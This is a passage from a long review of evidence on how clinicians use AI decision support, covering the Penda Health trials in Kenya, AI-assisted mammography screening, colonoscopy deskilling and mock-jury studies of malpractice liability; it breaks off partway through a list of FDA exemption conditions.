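The clinicians rated the advice 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when the screen listed the measurements behind it, but they were no more likely to follow it. They found the cases harder when they saw several treatments ranked side by side than when they had no AI, possibly because there was more to think about. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, though, so growing familiarity or tiredness could explain part of either result.

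To design an AI for sepsis, Shao Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, first asked clinicians why they had abandoned an alarm in their hospital's records system. They concluded that an AI should help earlier, while clinicians are still forming hypotheses and gathering data. Besides suggesting laboratory tests, as described earlier, their prototype forecasts how a patient's risk will develop and shows how uncertain the forecast is. Six clinicians reviewed it and were encouraging. That is a reasonable basis for building the next version, but it is too little evidence to expect better diagnoses.

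### "Options available to you"

A smaller change would be to reword the recommendation. In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three doctors and four nurses from an intensive-care unit in Bristol, in two groups. Participants thought that staff would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this", even if the content was the same. One doctor would trust a list of factors supporting a patient's discharge more than a repeated statement that the patient could go.

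If they are right, the gentler wording should make people more willing to take bad advice as well as good, since it doesn't help them tell the two apart. One of the doctors also worried that, if shown three options, he or she might think only about those three and miss a fourth. The same doctor was "really uncomfortable" with a system recommending an action, so the preference for options was mixed even within one interview.

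The interviews lasted about 35 minutes and included no consultants, the senior doctors who usually make the final decision. The interviews are useful for learning what might annoy or reassure staff, but an experiment would be needed to test whether the wording changes anyone's decisions, and it would be easy to run.

### Clinicians who use a chatbot to look things up

Clinicians given a general-purpose language model and no instructions may not treat it as an adviser. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 American clinicians, half of them trainees, work through two complicated cases based on real patient records.

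In 86 per cent of the encounters, the clinicians used the model to look up facts such as doses, guidelines and reasons not to give a drug. They usually gave it plenty of detail about the patient, but in 70 per cent of encounters they only skimmed the reply. One worked out a complete antibiotic plan aloud, then asked how to adjust the dose of one drug for poor kidney function. This participant was looking for "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay", and stopped reading when the number appeared, before the discussion of alternative treatments.

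These clinicians had, in a sense, created their own human-first design. They formed the plan, kept control of it and used the AI for information. Several said they deliberately kept its role narrow, although they believed it could do more. Using the AI this way limits the harm its bad advice can do, but also limits its chance to correct a clinician's mistake. If the antibiotic was the wrong choice, learning the correct dose would only have made the clinician more comfortable with it.

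In the second phase of the study, Rahdari and colleagues had five clinicians write a note to a specialist, as they would for a human colleague, and then give that note to the model. They found that the clinicians engaged more deeply with the replies. Five people are too few to establish much, but the result fits Everett's larger trial, in which physicians who had to read a criticism of their answers often improved them. Clinicians may therefore be willing to accept criticism that they wouldn't think to ask for.

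### What clinicians want and what helps them

In a 2024 Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, which Lawton and colleagues cite, 54 per cent felt confident that they could ignore an AI's recommendation if they disagreed with it. Among doctors already using AI, the figure was 58 per cent. Only 30 per cent were clear about who would be responsible for a mistake made with an AI system.

Almost all doctors in the Sermo survey wanted to keep final authority. Together with that result, these figures suggest that many doctors want an authority they aren't sure they could exercise, though the comparison is loose because the two surveys asked different people. Even the confident doctors may be overestimating themselves, given how much the clinicians in Shared CAIRE were unsettled by disagreement once a patient was in the room.

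The Shared CAIRE clinicians also feared deskilling, mostly in others. Senior doctors thought their own experience would protect them, but that juniors who relied on an AI might never gain that experience. One worried that AI would take away the "clinical sixth sense" that doctors develop over many years. An information-only tool would at least keep juniors making the decisions, which may be part of its appeal, but the researchers did not measure skill.

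Buçinca's experiment on meals and Mastrianni's on trauma care both suggested that people don't always decide better with the designs they like more. Clinicians' preferences still matter to a hospital, since a tool they switch off can't help anyone, but asking what clinicians prefer is a poor substitute for checking their decisions.

In Shared CAIRE, two of the three cases in each specialty had a clear right answer, so the researchers could have counted how often clinicians reached it under each model. But with about ten consultations per model, only a very large difference would have stood out from chance. A larger trial could give every clinician both Model 3 and Model 4, on different patients with known answers, and record which they preferred and how often they were right with each. If most preferred the information alone but did better with the recommendation, the hospital would know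 how many correct decisions it would lose by following their preference.

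## Evidence from systems used on patients

Clinics and screening programmes already use several of these designs on patients, and researchers have run large studies of a few. Field studies include conditions that vignettes leave out, such as queues, half-written notes and slow software. But researchers can't ethically plant dangerous advice in a real patient's record, so field studies rarely show how often clinicians abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Most compare care with and without the AI.

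### A silent checker in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda built AI Consult and tried it on nearly 40,000 visits.

An earlier version gave feedback only when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct feedback. The new version checks every visit. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

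- Green means no concern, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious safety concern. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can then leave the plan unchanged.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast, but left the diagnosis to her. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

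Penda first planned to check the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Sivaraman and colleagues warn more generally that advice useful in an experiment may be unnecessary if it arrives after the clinician has entered the order.

The first interface also showed nothing when all was well, and clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was on its way. Penda added the green tick to stop this. The tick solves the problem of waiting, but clinicians may take it as approval, and it is an unreliable one. Independent physicians graded a sample of visits without knowing what colours the software had given them:

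| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colours carry information, but physicians judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick contained an error. For the choice of tests, error rates were about 30 per cent under all three colours, with no detectable difference between them. A checker with that weakness would be little help to the man with chest pain, whose doctor has left out a scan. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because physicians who graded the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

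#### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool, so 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. For those without it, the software ran in the background and recorded the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians then graded 5,666 visits from the written record.

During the main seven weeks, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35 to 29 per cent, and the share with a treatment error from about 57 to 49 per cent.

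In the month before that, the tool had much less effect. Treatment errors were only 4 per cent lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, although only one group could see the alerts. Part of the cause was that replies arrived too late to be useful when many clinicians were using the system at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines.

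Penda cut the average reply time to under three seconds and coached clinicians to write during the visit. It appointed an enthusiast at each clinic to help colleagues. It also sent clinicians their own rates of unresolved red alerts and their rankings. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved alert fell to 20 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent in the group without it. The changes overlapped in time, so the study can't show which worked.

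The ranking may have helped patients, but it also made disagreeing with the AI riskier for clinicians. In more than half of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, the independent physicians found no diagnostic error. Clinicians may have had good reason to leave those alerts unresolved, but doing so still counted against them. Clinicians at Penda formally had the final say, but managers could see how often they overrode the AI. Modi (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that when an organisation monitors overrides, following the AI can seem safer than using one's own judgement.

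The error figures may also overstate the improvement in care, because graders saw only the notes and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Taking a fuller history can itself improve care, though, since a question about recent surgery could save a patient with a clot. Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

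#### Whether patients did better

Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients didn't answer the call. What patients reported may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care, because some evidently wanted drugs they didn't need. Patients who the graders thought had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (8 per cent) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12 per cent).

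A randomised trial, the Kenyan one that Ranji cites, followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on 103 clinical officers and 9,347 patients at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

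Treatment failed for 102 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 in the control group (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, but the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment matters because patients were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23 per cent of the AI group and 9 per cent of the control group. Because the estimate changes direction after adjustment, it is weak evidence of either benefit or harm.

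The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent, which would be an unusually large effect for a pop-up. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's leaders, told Michigan Public that detecting a realistic difference would take about 139,000 patients.

The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in its control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult and may have kept some of what they learned. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice.

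A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly than the control group's. But the researchers found no such improvement in the specific conditions they tracked. Among feverish patients, 42 per cent received the correct antibiotic treatment in the AI group and 46 per cent in the control group. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 per cent of adults in the AI group and 5.5 per cent in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the antibiotic comparison involved only 315 patients. Still, if the better notes reflected much better care, these figures would probably show some sign of it.

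The model cost about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify using the tool. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group after adjustment.

### Red alerts that clinicians set aside

At Penda, clinicians seem to have rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, which was the main worry raised by the planted-error experiments. The Kenyan panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the randomised trial and rated 92 per cent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It rated 4 per cent neutral and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

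Clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5 per cent of these cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases. That is about three times the share in which clinicians followed none of the advice, so the panel must also have faulted many who followed only part of it.

There are two reasons to treat the 71.6 per cent figure with caution. The panel saw the AI's advice when it judged the clinicians' responses, so it worked in AI-first order and may have anchored on that advice. It also judged from records, and some alerts that looked sensible on paper may have been irritating in practice. One clinician in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down.

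Missed alerts may nevertheless have contributed to serious harm. In the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a repeat check of the child's breathing. This happened in the first weeks, when alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse also died. That patient's clinician was in the group without the tool, so the alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs were logged but not shown.

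Ignoring alerts can also be sensible. Most of the American sepsis alarm's alerts were false, so a doctor who dismissed every one would usually have been right. Sánchez reports that the alarm also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so the absence of an alert was little reassurance. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how good the alerts are. Doctors can hardly judge this themselves, because they see one alert at a time and never the totals.

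### Breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. The radiologists examine hundreds of images to find a few cancers, which makes the work repetitive and hard to staff.

Clinics in the United States widely adopted an older generation of software, called computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. Large studies of routine screening found no clear gain in accuracy, and some found more false alarms. Systems based on machine learning have done considerably better, and screening programmes have used them for more than marking spots.

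#### Deciding how many radiologists look

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, and this score determined whether one radiologist read it (scores of 1 to 9) or two (a score of 10). The radiologists could see the scores and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist still decided every case.

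According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 per cent of the examinations went to a single reader. This arrangement needs about 110 readings for every 100 women, compared with 200 in ordinary screening, which is consistent with the 44 per cent fall in reading workload that the trial reported.

Although fewer people read the mammograms, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also assessed missed cancers by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due.

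| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The result still met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. This is reassuring because the eye-tracking experiment with British screening staff had suggested that readers miss cancers when the AI marks nothing. That experiment deliberately included many cancers the AI had missed, which are rare in ordinary screening. So even if readers do look less carefully at unmarked images, the harm can be small compared with the benefit on marked ones.

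The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the drop would be about 0.6. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Radiologists would have found some of them then, perhaps at a later stage, and others might never have harmed the woman. The AI group's higher sensitivity doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it counts every cancer found at screening as a success. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

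MASAI is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but it can't show which part led radiologists to find more cancers. They may have found more because of the marks, or because they looked harder when they saw a score of 10. The trial also used the score to direct more of the radiologists' attention to the women most likely to need it, a use of AI that the argument over recommendations tends to overlook. The time saved on the other women matters a great deal to a programme that is short of radiologists.

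#### A second look after a clear result

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a large field test of AI that checks a clinician's judgement only after the clinician has made it. The German study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, and two radiologists read each examination. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software's "safety net" showed an alert and marked the area. The radiologist could then keep or change the first judgement.

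The alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, fewer than one in 100. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times (48 per cent), and 204 of those women had cancer. That is about an eighth of the cancers in the AI group, though the other reader might have caught some of them. After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with no increase in the number of women called back for more tests.

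These radiologists were far more willing to change a first answer than Fogliato's veterinary radiologists or Küper's dermatologists. This is probably partly because accepting an alert only sent the images to a meeting where colleagues would discuss them, without committing the radiologist to a diagnosis of cancer. The alerts were also rare, and nearly a fifth of those that radiologists accepted led to a cancer diagnosis. We can't tell from the figures how many of the 1,156 rejections were mistakes.

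The same software also worked in AI-first order, tagging more than half of the examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone had read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 on those with no label. They disagreed with the tag and sent the case to a meeting 8,032 times, which led to only 20 cancer diagnoses. In a simulation in which nobody read the tagged examinations, the AI group would still have found about 17 per cent more cancers than the control group and called back 15 per cent fewer women. Emanuel and colleagues could fairly cite this as a task in which human checking adds little.

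But the "normal" tag may have made the radiologists' check less useful. The software also tagged examinations in the control group, but radiologists didn't see those tags. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 tagged examinations in that group, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 20 among 154,891 in the AI group, or 0.13 per 1,000. Radiologists who see "normal" may look less carefully, as the eye-tracking experiment would predict. But the numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so the two groups of women may have differed. The tag may have led radiologists to miss about 0.1 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations, while the safety net contributed about 0.8 per 1,000 women screened.

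Radiologists' freedom to choose when to use the AI also limits the study's main result, because they tended to use it on easier examinations. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and their checks suggest the correction worked. Still, MASAI provides better evidence that AI causes the improvement because it used random assignment.

#### Comparing one design with another

In a third arrangement, which resembles the design with two independent opinions, the AI and the radiologists read separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each case without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

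Every examination had all three readings, so the researchers could compare several combinations on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0 to 9), and the AI alone found about as many as the two radiologists. The review advises against averaging these results with MASAI's because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

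ScreenTrustCAD comes closer than most field studies to comparing designs, but it varied who read the images, not how the AI presented its findings. Hardly any field study has shown one group of clinicians an AI's answer before they gave their own and another group the same answer afterwards, or compared evidence alone with a recommendation. MASAI and the German study used different software and reading rules in different countries, so the difference between their results can't show whether triage or a safety net is the better use of AI.

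### What happens to skill without the AI

The clinicians in the Shared CAIRE consultations feared that AI would weaken junior doctors' skills, but the best-known evidence on deskilling concerns experienced doctors.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the live video. With this help, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 40 to 55 per cent in one randomised trial and from 20 to 29 per cent in another. Most of the additional adenomas in the first trial were small.

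Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

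A loss of skill would explain this, but so would other changes. After the AI was introduced, some patients still had a colonoscopy without it. If they were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if skill had not declined. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but other differences could still have affected the result. The season or the workload may also have changed. A study that assigned some centres to wait for the AI would have dealt with most of these problems.

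Even if the fall is real, it might not reflect lost skill. Endoscopists who were used to the marks may have looked less carefully without them, and they might recover within weeks of noticing. The study didn't follow them long enough to find out. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no other study that measured clinicians' unaided performance after they had used AI. There is therefore little evidence for Emanuel and colleagues' claim that supervision will become less useful as skills fade.

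Even a real loss wouldn't necessarily make the AI harmful overall. If AI raises detection by 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on, as in the two trials, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, a clinic that used it for more than about 30 to 40 per cent of colonoscopies would still find more adenomas than before. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different hospitals. The loss would matter most to patients at clinics that use the AI only occasionally or where it often breaks down.

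In Korom's study of AI Consult, however, clinicians seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. At the start of the study, 45 per cent of visits in the AI group triggered a red alert on the clinician's first attempt at some part of the record. By the end, 35 per cent did, while the rate in the other group stayed between 45 and 50 per cent.

The difference in design may explain these results. The colonoscopy software marks a growth while the doctor is still looking, so she gets less practice at finding it herself. AI Consult responds after the clinician has written a note, so she keeps practising and gets corrected. But the two studies differ in almost every other way, including the task, the country and the clinicians' experience. The Kenyan study's measure also comes from the AI itself, and clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that met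 its criteria.

Korom's study also did not test anyone with the tool switched off. The randomised trial may have done so by accident, if its control group included clinicians who had used AI Consult a few days earlier. Comparing them with colleagues in the same group who had never used it would be an easy first test of whether such a checker makes clinicians better or worse at working without it.

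## Mock-jury experiments and the rules on clinicians' responsibility

Managers at Penda could see how often clinicians left red alerts unresolved, which gave clinicians a reason to follow the AI even when they disagreed with it. The threat of a lawsuit can work the same way. If courts are harsher on doctors who overrule an AI than on doctors who follow it, following it is legally safer, whatever the doctor thinks is wrong with the patient. The reverse would give doctors a reason to reject good advice.

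Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a doctor who can either confirm an AI's diagnosis quickly or make her own with more effort. Bearing a larger share of the liability pushes her towards making her own diagnosis, but only because Xiao assumes that hers is more accurate. If the AI were more accurate, a larger share would push her towards confirming its diagnosis.

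### The clinician as liability sink

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and colleagues argue that clinicians may absorb the legal blame for an AI's errors much as a heat sink absorbs heat. Guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a health professional to make the final decision and warns that she may be legally accountable for it. Yet she had no part in building the system and may not know its weaknesses. For example, an AI that recommends insulin might be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds without the doctor knowing. The paper compares her to a driver who must take over the moment a self-driving car hands back control. In many Tesla collisions, the software did this less than a second before impact.

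Rejecting the AI's advice also carries a legal risk, as with the endocrinologist who had to document and defend overriding a cancer flag. Lawton and colleagues doubt that having the doctor decide before she sees the AI's answer solves the problem. She is safe if the two agree, but if they disagree she faces the same dilemma.

The argument also depends on whom an injured patient is likely to sue. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor's care fell below the required standard and caused the harm. In a product liability claim against the software's maker, the patient has to prove a defect in a program that even specialists may struggle to interpret, and proving it is slow and expensive.

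British law makes the second route harder still. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates modern software and does not appear to count a program supplied without hardware as a product. Courts also judge a product as it was when supplied, so later updates don't count, and manufacturers can use a "state-of-the-art" defence. A doctor who loses can ask the developer to contribute, but she has to prove that the developer was liable, and its contract may rule out such claims. Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, likewise expect courts in England and Wales to hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects.

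This argument is strong on who gets sued but weaker on who loses and who pays. An employer is normally liable for its employee's negligence, so a hospital will often pay the damages. The doctor still suffers, because the claim depends on finding her at fault, and clinicians involved in serious errors can develop depression or worse.

A doctor who follows wrong advice isn't automatically negligent, either. English courts use the Bolam test. As Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains, the test is whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way. If many competent doctors would have trusted the chest-pain system, the junior doctor who followed it has a defence. Holm and colleagues think over-reliance on a good AI would usually not be negligent, but they concede that under ordinary principles the junior doctor is negligent if an emergency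 specialist would have made the right decision.

If the doctor wasn't negligent and the patient can't prove a defect, the patient gets nothing. Holm and colleagues therefore favour no-fault compensation, as in New Zealand. Since 2005, injured patients there have had to show only that the injury wasn't a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, not that anyone made a medical error. Such a scheme would remove much of the legal pressure on doctors to follow or overrule an AI. It also costs more, and critics think removing blame makes clinicians less careful.

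### What mock jurors think of a doctor who overrules an AI

Real verdicts are too rare to show how courts will treat malpractice cases involving AI. According to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), the head of the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI. Researchers have instead asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

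*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a November Axios report (Bettelheim, 2026), describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one of the experiment's two cases, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

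When the AI caught the problem the radiologist missed, 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7 per cent in the second. They were less likely to do so when the AI also missed it. Installing an accurate AI may therefore increase the legal risk to a hospital's radiologists, because each time they wrongly dismiss one of its findings, there is a record that the AI was right.

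Fewer participants blamed the radiologist when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. A hypothetical example shows why that information is relevant. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 45 of those 50 along with 48 of the 950 normal scans. More than half of its flags are then false alarms, so a radiologist has to reject many of them to do her job properly, but a juror sees only the one she should have accepted.

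Bernstein worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering extra scans whenever the AI flags something. With these numbers, that could mean further tests for 48 healthy people in every 1,000.

### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the order of reading changes how jurors judge the same mistake. The experiment appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes it. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted to give t-PA, a drug that can make a brain bleed worse, so a radiologist first checked a CT scan for bleeding. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

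Half the participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The others learned that the radiologist had read it twice, first without the AI and then with its flag, and had reached the same wrong conclusion both times. All had been told that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in such circumstances.

| How the radiologist read the scan | Jurors who found a breach of duty |
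|---|---|
| Once, after the AI's flag | 106 of 142 (75%) |
| Twice, before and after the flag | 74 of 140 (53%) |

The gap is about 22 percentage points, and a standard calculation gives a confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. The lower of the two percentages is close to the earlier result for cases with no AI. Reading the scan first therefore seems to remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with an AI that turns out to be right. The doctor still faces the dilemma, but jurors judge her less harshly for getting it wrong, which partly addresses Lawton and colleagues' doubt about answering first.

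AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that the single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. This explanation is strange because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Jurors may instead have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had taken more care.

The experiment can't show whether jurors credited the radiologist for reading the scan twice or for reading it before seeing the AI's result. The abstract of the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, is consistent with both explanations. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's flag visible both times, would have distinguished between them. If jurors credit any second reading, a hospital could get the same legal protection without hiding the AI's result during the first.

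#### Legal safety and patient safety

The jurors' leniency doesn't mean that patients are safer when radiologists read first, since both patients suffered the same injury. The radiologist who read twice saw no reason to change the first answer, which is how someone anchored on that answer would behave. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's study rarely changed their first answers either, so jurors may be forgiving an error that reading first helped to cause.

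A radiologist's legal risk depends on both how often patients are harmed and how jurors judge the radiologist. At the rates in this experiment, reading the scan before seeing the AI's result would reduce findings against radiologists unless it increased missed bleeds by about 41 per cent or more. The experiments on reading order give no reason to expect an increase that large, but they didn't test brain bleeds.

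Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that reading twice may also take longer. Fogliato's clinician-first readers were no slower than the others, but they only had to revise their answers after seeing the AI's output, which is less work than a full second reading. Asking for a second look only when the AI disagrees would take less time. The German screening programme's safety net worked this way, and its alerts were rare. In Bernstein's case, the AI disagreed, so the scan would still have had a second look.

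Recording a first answer could also work against the radiologist. Suppose she correctly notes a bleed, sees that the AI found nothing, and withdraws her finding. The patient's lawyer would then have written evidence that she had the right answer and gave it up. The experiment did not cover cases where the AI missed the problem, so it can't show how jurors would react to that record.

### How physicians judge each other

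In Germany, where juries don't make these judgements, courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses of 248 German physicians with those of 1,202 American and 1,358 German members of the public. The paper came out in September 2026, but the responses date from 2023 and 2024. It repeats an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which had 2,000 American participants.

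Each participant read one version of a case about Ella, a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her physician had either accepted or rejected that advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

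| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the AI's advice when that advice was standard care. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting its advice similarly.

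Americans rated a physician about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose given, whether or not that dose was standard. They rated a physician about 0.3 points higher for giving the standard dose. A physician who departs from standard care thus gets some protection if an AI recommended it, and gets the lowest rating if the AI advised against it.

These results support only half of the liability-sink argument. They support the worry about rejecting advice, but jurors judged the physician who followed harmful non-standard advice no more harshly than the one who rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. This is only partly good news for anyone who wants doctors to rely on their own judgement, because the safest course is to agree with the AI when it recommends standard care.

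The effects were small, though. The largest difference in any column was less than one point. Every average was above the middle of the scale, so most participants probably thought each decision was defensible. Bernstein's participants were much harsher, perhaps because missing a visible bleed looks like a plain mistake, whereas choosing a dose looks like a matter of opinion.

### What an invented case leaves out

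An online participant reads a page of text and answers alone, whereas a real juror may hear from the patient's family, listen to two experts who contradict each other, and argue with other jurors before reaching a verdict. Any of these could change how the AI's flag affects the juror's decision. For example, a defence expert could explain that half of such flags are false.

The cases also settle questions about causation that lawyers often dispute. They leave no doubt that Ella's doctor caused her decline and that the missed bleed led to the brain damage. In the case of the man with chest pain, a court would have to decide whether an earlier lung scan would have saved him. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't cover how likely harm is. Following good advice may reduce a doctor's legal risk mainly by preventing injuries.

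Selection is also a problem, because Tacconelli's final American sample included only 1,202 of 2,291 participants after the researchers excluded those who didn't finish or failed attention checks. The physicians in that study worked at academic hospitals and weren't necessarily experienced court experts. Both research teams used one or two cases, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often doctors would lose in court. The comparisons between versions of a case are more useful, particularly the brain-bleed result, since in two separate experiments about three-quarters of participants blamed the radiologist for overruling the AI.

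### The American test of independent review

Regulators influence the design of these tools before anything goes wrong. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision support is exempt. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
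2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
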